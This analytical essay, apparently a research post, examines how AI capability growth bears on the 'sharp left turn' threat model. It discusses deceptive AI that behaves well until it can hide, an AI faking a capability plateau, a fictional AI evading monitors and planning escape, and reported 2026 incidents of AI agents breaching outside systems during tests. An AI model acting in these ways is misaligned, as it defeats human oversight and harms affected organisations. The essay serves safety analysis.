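These examples and an ordinary straight line, which is continuous and easy to forecast, cover every combination of continuity and predictability. Adding a known trend of *a* points per month to any of them raises its average speed by *a* without creating or removing jumps. Forecast errors don't change either, because everybody knows the trend. Every combination therefore exists in a slow version and a fast one.

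### Where the properties constrain each other

The proof concerns forecasts over a fixed period, such as a month. Over much shorter periods, continuity does help. The Brownian path that typically moves 4 points in a month moves only about 0.15 points in an hour, so a forecast of no change over the next hour will be nearly right. A Poisson jump is very unlikely in any given hour, but if one happens, the same forecast is wrong by the full size of the jump.

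A limit on the slope guarantees short-range predictability for as long as the limit holds. If a measure never rises by more than L points a month, its level h months from now can be at most L × h points higher. Suppose the limit is 5 points a month and a score that cannot fall stands at 40. Next month it will be between 40 and 45, so a guess of 42.5 can't be more than 2.5 points out. The range for a year ahead is 40 to 100, which is too wide to be a useful forecast. The guarantee doesn't cover Brownian motion, because its path can be as steep as one likes over short enough periods. A limit also rules out jumps, so anybody who claims a limit is also claiming continuity.

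Average speed limits how often large jumps can happen, but it doesn't determine when the next one will come. If a score never falls and gains 2 points a year in the long run, jumps of 50 points can happen no more than once every 25 years on average. After twenty years without any change in the score, the technology may have stopped improving or may be about to jump.

The trend-based definition treats a discontinuity as progress far above what the past would suggest, so if a technology has had no discontinuity in this sense, extending its trend has never badly underestimated it. Somebody who takes comfort in progress having been both continuous in this sense and predictable is therefore counting much of the same evidence twice. But continuity in this sense still allows errors of up to ten years of progress, which is an enormous amount in a fast-growing field. It also doesn't rule out overestimates.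 The record temperature for superconductivity stood still for thirteen years after 1973, which doesn't count as a discontinuity, yet a forecaster who expected steady gains would have been wrong every year.

None of the constraints determines when a takeoff will begin. Suppose again that superintelligence needs 10³⁴ operations of training and the first transformative AI needs a third as many. If the largest run so far has used 10²⁷ operations, and the largest runs grow tenfold every three years, superintelligence is 21 years away, but the last threefold increase, from transformative AI to superintelligence, takes only about 17 months. This takeoff is smooth and short, but it doesn't begin for almost 20 years. The figures are invented, but they show that a short takeoff can follow two decades of gradual improvement.

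### Why they tend to occur together

In practice the three properties are correlated, because the same causes affect all of them. Heavy, steady effort makes a trend more predictable, and it also makes jumps less likely, because somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. Few people were working on flight, and it arrived abruptly and unexpectedly. But the Manhattan Project was one of the largest research efforts in history and still produced a jump, because physics allowed little between conventional and nuclear explosives.

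Feedback can make growth both fast and hard to forecast. The accelerating curve that goes to infinity at month 60 finishes its third doubling at about month 29. If each doubling took 15 per cent less time than the one before, instead of 20 per cent, the third would end at about month 31, a difference that the error in most measurements would hide. But that curve would not go to infinity until month 80. Although both curves are smooth, a small uncertainty about how quickly the doublings shorten creates a twenty-month uncertainty about when the curve goes to infinity.

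The historical record shows the correlation too. Ten of the trends that Grace and her colleagues studied looked linear at some points and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. The twenty that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to have a discontinuity. Part of this difference probably comes from the method, since a jump can make a linear trend look exponential.

About half of the trends with a consistent shape had a discontinuity at some point. That share is high because the sample favoured discontinuous trends, but it shows that a regular past did not guarantee a regular future. Evidence about one property can change the odds on another, but it adds very little once someone has measured the other directly. If smooth technologies have usually been slow, that is a weak reason to expect AI to be slow, and time horizons that double about every four months are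 a much stronger reason to expect fast growth.

The correlation also depends on causes that may not apply to AI. Smooth growth has tended to be slow partly because people did the research, and their total working hours could not double every few months. AI systems that did the research could remove that limit without making growth less smooth.

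## Which property each premise of the alignment-breakdown argument needs

Since continuity, speed and predictability can vary independently, evidence about one of them may have no bearing on the sharp left turn. That depends on where the argument uses the property. Soares doesn't set out his argument in numbered steps, but it comes down to four premises:

- A: AI systems reach a level at which they act competently far outside their training.
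- B: Whatever made earlier systems behave well does not carry over to that level.
- C: Evidence from before that level neither reveals the failure nor allows a fix.
- D: Afterwards, people have too little time or power to correct it.

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) breaks the argument down in much the same way, but merges C and D into the claim that humans can't intervene. People may not notice the transition, or they may notice it but not make progress on alignment in time. C and D are worth keeping separate because better tests would help with the first problem, while the second requires more time.

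Krakovna and colleagues say that the threat is worse if capabilities generalize in a sudden transition, or if many abilities generalize at once, but that the argument requires neither. They suggest that a jump could happen if an AI improves steadily at many skills but lacks one it needs to use the others well, and then gains that skill. The missing skill might be an understanding of its own situation, including how its developers train and use it.

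One way to find out what each premise depends on is to check whether it still holds when the sudden leap is replaced by a different path. In one case, AI climbs smoothly from today's level to a dangerous one in three months. In another, it makes the same climb over thirty years. In a third, it jumps there overnight, on a date everyone has known five years in advance.

| Premise | Steep curve, three months | Slow, smooth curve, thirty years | Jump forecast five years ahead |
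|---|---|---|---|
| A: competence far outside training | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| B: good behaviour does not carry over | Can hold | Can hold, though each new system differs less from the last | Can hold |
| C: earlier evidence does not help | Easier to satisfy, because there is little time to use the evidence | Holds only if weaker systems are a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave | Holds only if knowing the date does not show how alignment will fail |
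| D: too little time or power afterwards | Holds if a remedy takes longer than the time left | Fails, unless the harm is irreversible or people have lost the power to act | No time afterwards, but five years to prepare |

### Competence far outside training

Premise A is about a level of ability. An AI that took thirty years to reach that level can do the same things as one that got there overnight.

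Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, explains what the level consists of. He traces human progress to generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that new ideas build on old ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero could improve without new data because a chess simulator showed which positions led to a win. Proof-checking software can do the same in mathematics. But no such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business, where people rely on a sense of whether ideas fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment.

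Quintin Pope, a critic of the sharp left turn, argues that humans became far more capable than other animals because they pass ideas to one another much faster. Language models already absorb ideas quickly, so he expects no comparable leap from AI. Byrnes replies that Pope's argument covers only generating and transmitting ideas, and that an AI that could also select and accumulate them might go far beyond existing human knowledge.

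This dispute is about whether a jump is still to come, but premise A can be true whoever is right. Discernment could improve gradually and still cross a threshold. Suppose an AI adds ten false ideas a day to its notes and can find and delete up to nine. The errors pile up, and whatever it builds on them becomes less reliable. If a small improvement lets it find and delete up to eleven a day, the errors stop piling up and it can keep building.

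### Jump, kink or speed in the human case

Airspeed, one of the curves that Soares says humans "sharply kinked", has a kink but no jump. The Wright Flyer flew at 30 miles an hour, slower than a racing pigeon. Aeroplanes then improved in small steps, taking about twenty years to overtake a diving falcon, which can exceed 200 miles an hour. On a graph covering the roughly 150 million years of birds, those steps would look like a vertical line, because a century takes up less than a millionth of its width.

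The kink also came roughly 300,000 years after modern humans appeared. People with brains much like ours spent almost all of that time unable to fly. This fits one of the objections Soares reports, that humans owe their power to the invention of culture. The delay doesn't refute him, since human culture may require a certain level of general intelligence, but it shows that the effects of reaching that level can take a very long time to appear.

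Soares also says that alignment fails "in the same stroke" as capabilities leap forward. The human case doesn't support this if it means the same moment. Human drives still served genetic fitness well enough for the population to reach about a billion by 1800, and cheap, reliable contraception spread only after that. Byrnes explains the delay by noting that people had to learn how the world works before they could create options that did not exist in the ancestral environment, such as hormonal birth control, ice cream and video games. Human drives diverged from fitness as those options multiplied, so the distance from the old environment mattered more than the speed at which people left it.

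In the human case, speed matters because it affects whether correction can keep up. Natural selection usually needs far more than the about nine generations since 1800 to reshape a species' drives, so technology changed too fast for it, even though the change took centuries. AI developers can respond within months or years and, unlike natural selection, can also act in advance. The comparison therefore applies to AI only if AI changes too fast for its developers to correct it, and we can't tell that from the shape of the curve of human abilities.

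### Good behaviour that does not carry over

Premise B requires that the system on which a safeguard fails differ in some relevant way from the systems on which it worked. Suppose developers train an AI by having people mark down bad answers. The method weakens when the answers become too hard for those people to judge, whether the AI reaches that point in a weekend or in a decade.

*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's post, describes how the difference could arise during training. A neural network may start out as a loose collection of habits that together roughly pursue some goals. Training strengthens whichever parts get better results, so parts that are good at pursuing long-term goals gain influence over the whole. Nothing in this process favours parts that share the goals of the original collection. These parts might gain influence gradually, or the network might switch suddenly,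 as in "grokking", when a network that has memorised its examples learns the general rule. Alignment could fail either way. The review offers this mechanism as an intuition, without experimental evidence, and the reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem.

An AI that was aligned beforehand might want to protect its goals through such a change, since a version of itself with different goals would not pursue the present ones. But it would need to be able to reflect on its goals before its other abilities grew sharply. If all its abilities generalized together, it would gain the means to protect its goals only when they were already at risk. Protecting its goals would also not help if they had matched its developers' wishes only in familiar situations.

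Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, raises a different objection to premise B in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He accepts that AI systems may have strange motives, but argues that this implies only that an AI will behave oddly in some situations, while disaster requires catastrophic behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no human would, yet they can still classify cats reliably enough in photographs unlike those they trained on.

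Carlsmith illustrates the point with an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Whether this AI lies when it matters depends on where the two concepts differ. He thinks small differences would matter much more if developers wanted an AI to remake the world according to its values. He instead wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. A rule against lying can rule out some actions without requiring the AI to maximise honesty, and he expects a slightly wrong version of such a rule to do less damage than slightly wrong goals pursued without limit.

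Carlsmith also doubts the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could not have pointed human motives at genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. Language models learn what "honest" and "helpful" mean early in training, so these concepts are more likely to shape their motives. He still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power.

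Byrnes reviews arguments that capabilities generalize further than alignment and arguments for the reverse, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the AI does on its own and how closely people supervise it. He ends up mostly pessimistic. An AI that teaches itself for a year can move much further from its training than one whose work people check every day. If both improve at the same rate, evidence about that rate won't show which will stay aligned.

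### Evidence that does not help in advance

In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's 2022 post, gives an example in which capability grows slowly, smoothly and predictably. He imagines someone who feels safe from a coup because their general gets only one new soldier a day. If a coup takes 10,000 soldiers, the general will have enough in a little over 27 years, and anybody can calculate the date. But every test of his loyalty before then takes place while a coup would fail.

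The general's strength is easy to forecast but his behaviour is not, as with Yudkowsky's AI that behaves well until it can hide everything. Premise C requires only that behaviour be hard to forecast. If the general were due to receive all 10,000 soldiers at once on a date fixed five years ahead, his employer would have time to prepare but would know no more about his loyalty.

The premise fails if the employer can learn today what the general would do with a full army. One way would be to read his mind and look for thoughts about whether a coup would succeed yet. Bensinger replies that an employer who finds such thoughts and trains them away still needs that training to hold when a coup would succeed. Another way would be to convince the general that he already has 10,000 soldiers and see what he does. A commenter under *Continuity Assumptions* thinks this would be hard with an AI, because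 the simulation would have to fool it while allowing every action the real world allows.

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that only pretends to behave well in safe situations from one that is sincere but behaves differently in dangerous ones. He thinks the second problem resembles ordinary machine learning, so researchers can study it by training systems on one range of situations and testing them on another. If the AI is pretending, more tests of the same kind won't help, because it will pass them all. Premise C is therefore most plausible for an AI that can recognise a test and has a reason to hide what it would do otherwise.

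Soares distrusts good test results because the tests may measure the wrong thing. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but Soares points out that this doesn't make chimps with enhanced intelligence any more likely to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of genetic fitness once they understand it. Likewise, an AI may learn to answer moral questions well without its answers showing what it will pursue when it has more options. This explains how C could be true, but it doesn't show that every possible test has the same flaw.

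### Time and power to correct the failure

Premise D is the only one that refers directly to calendar time. Soares doesn't need that time to be very short, since he writes that once people have AGI, they seem likely to kill themselves by accident "within a few years" unless somebody carries out a "pivotal act" (one that ends the danger). A few years is too short only if making AI safe takes longer.

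Commenters under *Continuity Assumptions* disagree about how much time would be enough and what developers would do with it. One sees no practical difference between a jump and a smooth 24-hour climb from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence. They expect people to squander even two years, but think thirty years would be "a different game". Kulveit replies that developers who control the training could halt a smooth climb, even a fast one.

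A slow climb weakens D unless the harm is irreversible. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), compares superintelligence to an asteroid that humanity can try to deflect only once, because failure would kill everybody. Suppose the asteroid is twenty years away and there is time to build only one rocket big enough to deflect it. Engineers can use those years to test smaller rockets on harmless rocks, which improves their chances, but they still get only one attempt at the asteroid.

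A commenter under Harms's post doubts that AI will involve any single attempt. The commenter expects many AI systems to gradually take on more responsibility while people find and fix their faults. The commenter cites Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which urged a journalist to leave his wife in 2023 and whose faults taught developers what to avoid in later releases.

Another commenter replied that people can also lose control gradually, and that the point of no return might come long before any AI seizes power. Much of the American stock market's value already depended on AI in 2025, and people in the same thread cited this as a reason not to restrict it. The commenter doubted that this had been true five years earlier. If this dependence keeps growing, people could notice a problem, have years to deal with it, and still be unable to act. This version of D holds even if capabilities grow slowly.

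### Thresholds on a smooth curve

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everybody. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit names thirteen of them in which he thinks discontinuity is the whole point or a large part of what makes the problem deadly. He adds that people who assume a jump in one variable often assume jumps in others. If they expect AI to suddenly become general, they may also expect it to suddenly become able to deceive, and end up dividing all AI systems into weak and strong, with nothing in between.

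A commenter answered that many of the thirteen points would still hold if AI capability grew smoothly. Some are about the order in which AI crosses certain thresholds. As the commenter reads him, Yudkowsky thinks people will stop understanding what goes on inside AI before it becomes able to kill everyone, and that it will become able to kill everyone before people can use it for a pivotal act. AI could cross these thresholds in that order whether it took a week or a century.

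Other points concern the shift from testing to use, since developers have to train and test a dangerous AI where it can't kill everyone and then use it where it can. The commenter notes that this difference remains even if today's system is only slightly better than yesterday's, as long as yesterday's fell just short of the threshold.

Kulveit replied that the threshold can move. He said no single AI can kill everyone now, and he would rather keep it that way by strengthening the rest of the world as AI improves. The commenter doubted this would work, because people with AI help would have to build defences against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, information warfare and many other dangers, each before an uncontrolled AI could exploit it. Unlike an uncontrolled AI, they would also have to obey laws, persuade the public to pay for precautions, and work with AI systems they didn't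 fully trust.

The commenter is right that a smooth curve can have dangerous thresholds, but Kulveit's proposal shows why the slope still matters. Suppose the defenders' AI is three months behind an uncontrolled one. If capability doubles every four months, the uncontrolled AI is about 1.7 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the uncontrolled AI is about 8,000 times as capable. The defenders could therefore fall hopelessly behind without any jump in capability. If growth is slower, they might keep up, and one AI may never be able to overpower everyone else.

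### The dispute over the 2025 book

The same argument arose over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Collier's review, *More Was Possible* (2025), objects that the book's case rests on a fast takeoff that it barely explains. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one real test. Collier thinks this follows only if superintelligence is so unlike existing AI that nobody can learn much from studying current systems. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects more than one chance. She points out that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

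Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and Harms agrees. Harms notes that the AI in the book's fictional disaster can't improve itself much until humanity has lost control, because the authors wanted to show that an intelligence explosion wasn't necessary. He also objects that Collier treats "continuous" as if it meant slow.

Replying in the comments under Harms's post, Collier withdrew her claim that the book needs an intelligence explosion, but still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the book's story, engineers let an AI called Sable think for sixteen hours overnight. It finds a new way of thinking that its developers' monitoring tools can't follow, and makes a plan to escape. Collier asked why the lessons learned from earlier models would not help to contain Sable if it only does more intensely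 what those models had done.

In defence of the book, Bensinger says that its sixteen-hour run is based on the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model that had just attempted a difficult reasoning test, and that the field regularly takes steps of that size. Another defender, commenting under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quotes the book's explanation of how a safeguard fails. An alarm that reacts to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts may work in both English and Spanish, but not once the speaker starts thinking in terms of electricity and air pressure. An AI could make that change in a single night or over several years.

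Another commenter conceded that the story includes a sudden gain in ability that breaks the monitoring, but suggested that an update could also have scrambled the AI's reasoning enough to defeat the monitors without making it more capable. If so, the failure in premise B requires a change in the system, but not necessarily growth in capability.

Bensinger was answering MacAskill, a philosopher who had also criticised the book. He argues that a slower takeoff would help about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, and that giving alchemists ten years instead of one makes them only slightly likelier to turn lead into gold. Both comparisons assume that people couldn't learn enough about alignment in the extra years, which is the point in dispute. Ten years is useless to alchemists because chemistry cannot make gold, and neither fall gives the driver a chance to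 learn.

MacAskill's best guess in his reply is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do at current rates, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger explosion. But he asks how anyone can be so confident that alignment work will be insufficient, including work done with the help of roughly human-level AI. This is a question about premise C, and it would remain even if both sides agreed on the capability growth curve.

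Collier makes a related point about premise D. She thinks AI could surpass human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to take over the world, because tasks such as engineering a biological weapon might require slow experiments that intelligence can't replace. How people responded in the meantime would affect the outcome.

A jump would make the authors' confidence easier to justify, since it would leave no time to study nearly dangerous systems or respond to them. Collier thinks that without a jump their case is perhaps plausible, but not certain. Harms agrees that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He thinks it may be easy to predict that a misaligned superintelligence would be fatal, but much harder to know how good people will be at alignment when somebody first builds a superintelligence.

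## Time to respond on a steep curve and after a jump

A smooth but steep curve can leave very little time to respond. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* imagined an extreme case in which somebody thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and starts a training run. The system goes from nothing to a preschooler's intelligence in 24 hours, and from there to superintelligence in the next 24. Its growth is continuous in Kulveit's sense. The commenter didn't claim that this was realistic, only that continuity in such a case would bring none of the benefits Kulveit had listed.

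Most of those benefits come from systems of middling ability. If an AI tries to deceive people but is bad at it, researchers can study its attempts, test remedies on it, and show the results to people who doubted the danger. Once researchers have aligned a system about as capable as themselves, they can try to preserve that alignment in its successors. In the 24-hour climb, a middling system exists for perhaps an hour or two, possibly while the researchers are asleep.

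Kulveit had two replies. First, he said a world where this could happen would probably already contain systems that learned very fast and generalized a lot, so people would have had some warning from those systems before the 24-hour climb began. Second, he said developers could stop the training at roughly human level. He thought they might have the oversight to do so because a smaller AI disaster had already taught them that the technology was dangerous.

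Another commenter asked how the developers would know that the system was about to pass human level. A misaligned AI might be able to fake a plateau at that level until it had trained enough to become strongly superhuman. Its ability would still rise smoothly, but the performance the developers measured would stay flat.

The first commenter actually forecast a climb of perhaps a year or two. The commenter thought this wouldn't help much either, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause. Soares has described something closer to the 24-hour case. He wrote in 2018 that a new system would sometimes surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, shortly after it started working, and he didn't think this required a discontinuous leap in its learning.

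### Faster than people can act

According to a separate comment under *Continuity Assumptions*, a steep curve is equivalent in practice to a jump once the change "gets inside your OODA loop". OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle described by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A fighter pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out, then starts again. If the enemy completes each cycle faster, the pilot is always reacting to a situation that has already changed.

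Boyd's cycle can slow down at any step. Price (2023), discussing Boyd's 1987 briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control*, notes that uncertainty and doubt slow the orientation step, in which people work out what their observations mean. For example, someone who sees a worrying test result but can't tell whether it is a fluke can't yet decide what to do.

Under the commenter's rule, the same curve can be as bad as a jump for one responder and not for another. If the danger is a week away, an engineer who can cut off an AI's internet access in ten minutes has plenty of time, but a parliament that needs three years to pass a law is no better off than if it faced a jump.

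### How much notice a curve gives

A hospital manager can work out how much notice a smooth curve gives. Suppose the hospital has 800 beds for patients with a new disease, and the manager becomes alarmed when 100 are full. The number of patients must double three times to fill the hospital, which takes three months if it doubles every month and nine days if it doubles every three days.

The same calculation works for AI. The warning level is the capability at which a problem first becomes visible, and the danger level is the capability at which AI can do irreversible harm. If capability doubles every D months, the notice that people get from observation is

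W = D × log₂(danger level / warning level).

They lose some of that time before they read the signal correctly, and d is the length of this delay. They may also have a forecast, and F is how far ahead of the danger it comes, counted from when people trust it enough to act. R is the time they then need to understand the problem, decide what to do and put a working remedy in place. They succeed only if

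max(F, W − d) ≥ R.

In words, the larger of F and W − d must be at least R.

Suppose the danger level is eight times the warning level, or three doublings above it. Suppose also that people take one month to interpret the warning signal and that the remedy takes six months.

| Path to the danger level | Notice from observation | Left after a one-month delay | Lead time of forecast | Six-month remedy |
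|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 12 months | 11 months | None | Ready 5 months early |
| Doubles every month | 3 months | 2 months | None | 4 months late |
| Doubles every week | 3 weeks | None | None | Too late |
| Jump that nobody foresaw | None | None | None | Too late |
| Jump forecast 9 months ahead | None | None | 9 months | Ready 3 months early |

If capability doubles every week, AI reaches the danger level before anybody has understood the first warning, so the intermediate systems don't help. The jump that people forecast gives them more time than the smooth curve that doubles every month. On these figures, the remedy arrives in time on any curve that takes at least two and a third months to double.

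The curve that doubles every month is still better than an unforeseen jump because it leaves two months to respond. That is too short for the six-month remedy but long enough for a lesser one, such as withdrawing a model from sale. Whether a steep curve is as bad as a jump therefore depends on how long the remedy takes as well as on how steep the curve is.

The ratio of eight is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month remedy with a one-month delay is ready in time only if the danger level is at least 3.4 times the warning level. The ratio could also be less than one. In Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it can hide everything, the first visible sign of trouble may come after the AI has become dangerous. The logarithm is then negative, and slower growth leaves people unaware of the danger for longer. If the warning level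 is twice the danger level, they are unaware for four months when capability doubles every four months, and for seven months when it doubles every seven.

### What the formula leaves out

The doubling time D may change before AI reaches the danger level, as the doubling time of METR's time horizons already has. With a ratio of eight and a one-month delay, a doubling time of seven months would leave 20 months to respond, four months would leave 11, and 89 days would leave just under eight. The six-month remedy would be ready in time in each case, but with 14 months to spare at the slowest rate and less than two at the fastest.

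If doublings keep getting shorter, a wide gap between the warning and danger levels gives less time to respond than it seems to. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, three doublings take 9.8 months instead of 12, which is still enough. Ten doublings take 18 months instead of 40, so anyone who assumed a constant doubling time could badly overestimate how long they had.

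People may also not believe the signal, in which case d has no upper limit. Kulveit expected convincing examples of deception to persuade more people, which is one reason he valued middling systems. But the evidence may be easy to dismiss. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon covers almost the whole gap between warning and danger in the worked example, so anyone who wants to do nothing can point to the low end. Forecasts can be dismissed too, and a government that waits until Metaculus users and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts agree on a date for AGI may get no lead time.

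A forecast may also differ in usefulness from an observed warning that comes equally far ahead. Programmers preparing for the year 2000 knew exactly when dates stored with two digits would cause trouble, and they could set a test computer's clock forward to see what broke. People who expect a jump in AI can't do this, because no system of intermediate ability exists to test. They might need longer than six months to produce a remedy they have never been able to try.

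R can also shrink. *Building an civilisation scale OODA loop for the problem of AGI* suggests estimating how much AI could speed up science by timing steps such as gathering data, analysing it and thinking about the analysis, and separating the human part of each step from the rest. Suppose the six-month remedy consists of four months of human thought and two months of experiments that nobody can speed up. AI that made the thinking four times as fast would cut the total to three months, which is still a month too long for the curve that doubles every month. Developers might save more time by doing part of the work before any warning appeared.

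Finally, there may be no remedy to put in place. The first commenter is pessimistic about a climb of one or two years for this reason, since a year isn't enough if the solution takes ten. At a four-month doubling time, a ten-year remedy would need at least 30 doublings between warning and danger, a factor of over a billion. Someone who thinks alignment needs another decade of research can reasonably treat a one-year climb and an overnight jump as the same, but someone who thinks it needs six months can't.

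### How long discovery took in 2026

Nobody has had to respond to a superintelligence, but two incidents in 2026 show how long AI companies can take to notice a problem. In both, AI systems broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing the systems' hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

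Hugging Face had noticed the attack much sooner. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it that day, but realised only on 20 July that its own agents had carried it out.

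OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations* says that Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases of its models breaking into outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic informed the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

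| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | Earliest in April |
| Company discovers it | 19–20 July | 24 July |
| Company tells those affected | 20 July | 27 July |
| Company tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| First event to discovery | 8 or 9 days | About 12 to 16 weeks |
| Discovery to public disclosure | 1 or 2 days | 6 days |

Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found the incidents in about a day, so almost all of the delay came before anyone had looked. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company admitted it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the incidents either. Without OpenAI's announcement, the delay might have been much longer.

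The nine-day figure for OpenAI depends on what counts as the first signal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the first signal well before the attack, which would make d several weeks. The two cases also understate the typical delay, because nobody can measure the delay for incidents that remain undiscovered. Meta has since said that its models also hacked real systems during testing.

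OpenAI took longer to understand the incident than to discover it. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was still working with outside advisers to check its account of what the agents had done. It released a full technical report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists as 37 pages long. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis of one week's events.

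Even a full account of an incident may not settle whether it is a warning about alignment. Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. A misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests gave the models internet access, although Anthropic had told them they had none. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the models mistook the outside systems for part of the exercise. But an older model sometimes continued after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest one stopped. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the operational explanation or the older model's behaviour matters more.

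In the worked example, companies with delays like these would have time to respond at the current pace. Three doublings of four months each take a year, so a nine-day delay leaves almost the whole year, and a delay of 12 to 16 weeks leaves eight or nine months. The remedy takes six months, so either would be enough. If capability doubled every month, the three doublings would take only three months. A 12-week delay would then leave about a week, and a 16-week delay would leave no time.

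### How long a law takes

Laws usually take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, began a year later. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break those rules.

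A little over 63 months passed between the proposal and that power. In that time, a measure that doubles every four months doubles almost sixteen times and grows about 60,000-fold. Even with a seven-month doubling time, METR's first estimate, it doubles nine times and grows about 500-fold. A government that began drafting such a law at the first sign of a problem would need an enormous gap between the warning level and the danger level to finish in time.

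The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. The Act covers many uses of AI besides the most capable models, and the original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers settled those rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The power to fine came 44 months after that release, enough time for eleven doublings at the current pace, or about 2,000-fold growth. Companies had a year to comply before they could face fines, so the rules may have affected them earlier.

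Governments can act much faster in an emergency. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic.

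## What continuity adds when training can be stopped

A company can stop one of its own training runs within minutes, whereas even an emergency law takes days to pass. If an AI's capabilities are rising quickly but continuously towards a dangerous level, the company can stop training before they reach it and work on a remedy for as long as the pause lasts. This wouldn't work for a sudden jump in capabilities, which can't be stopped partway.

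Take the curve from the worked example that doubles every week, with a danger level eight times the warning level. The six-month remedy comes far too late if the climb continues. But suppose the developer tests the system at every doubling and can stop training within a day. In the worst case, it runs one test just before the system reaches the warning level and the next a week later. When training stops a day after that, capability is about 2.2 times the warning level, well short of eight. The notice W then doesn't have to cover the remedy time R. It has to cover only the gap between tests, g, and the time it takes to halt, H:

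W ≥ g + H

Here, that means 21 days compared with eight. The developer can also stop first and interpret the warning afterwards, so time spent interpreting it no longer uses up the notice. If the jump is unforeseen, W is zero and no schedule of tests helps.

### Kulveit's reasons

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit starts with the systems that a continuous path has to contain. One of them might be slightly better than people in some important field and reason quite generally, yet still be bad at planning how to kill everyone.

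He applies this to two common reasons for thinking alignment is hard. One is that developers have to succeed on the first try. If weaker systems have the same problem, developers probably get more than one try, because a failure on a weaker system needn't be fatal. The other is that an AI far cleverer than its developers is very difficult to align. Developers could avoid this by working up from an aligned system of about their own ability, though Kulveit claims only that this is hypothetically possible.

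In his example, developers train a large model with roughly current methods while constantly testing it on "tripwires", tasks that give it a chance to deceive or betray them. If the model's ability grows continuously, no single training step turns it from one that is hopeless at deception into one that can kill them. At some point they should see a model that deceives clumsily, which researchers can study.

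Finally, overseers can watch the critical measures and slow down or halt when the curve steepens. Kulveit thinks iterated distillation and amplification would warn them when this happens. In this method, people work with copies of an AI they trust to train a slightly stronger one, then repeat the process with the stronger one. Progress should slow as they approach a steep stretch, which would alert them, but they would cross a true jump at some step they could not identify beforehand.

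Kulveit doesn't think continuity makes AI safe. Even if developers aligned every human-level system almost perfectly, people could still end up powerless and with no idea what was happening in the world. Stopping training helps when a system becomes too capable for its safeguards, but it helps less if people gradually hand control to many systems that each pass their tests.

### Steep in time, smooth in compute

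Capability growth can look smooth or jumpy depending on whether it is plotted against calendar time or training effort. A developer that wants to be able to stop training needs growth to be smooth relative to something it controls, such as computation, which accumulates only while its chips are running.

For a system in training, the speed of growth is the product of two quantities:

capability gained per month = capability gained per doubling of compute × doublings of compute per month

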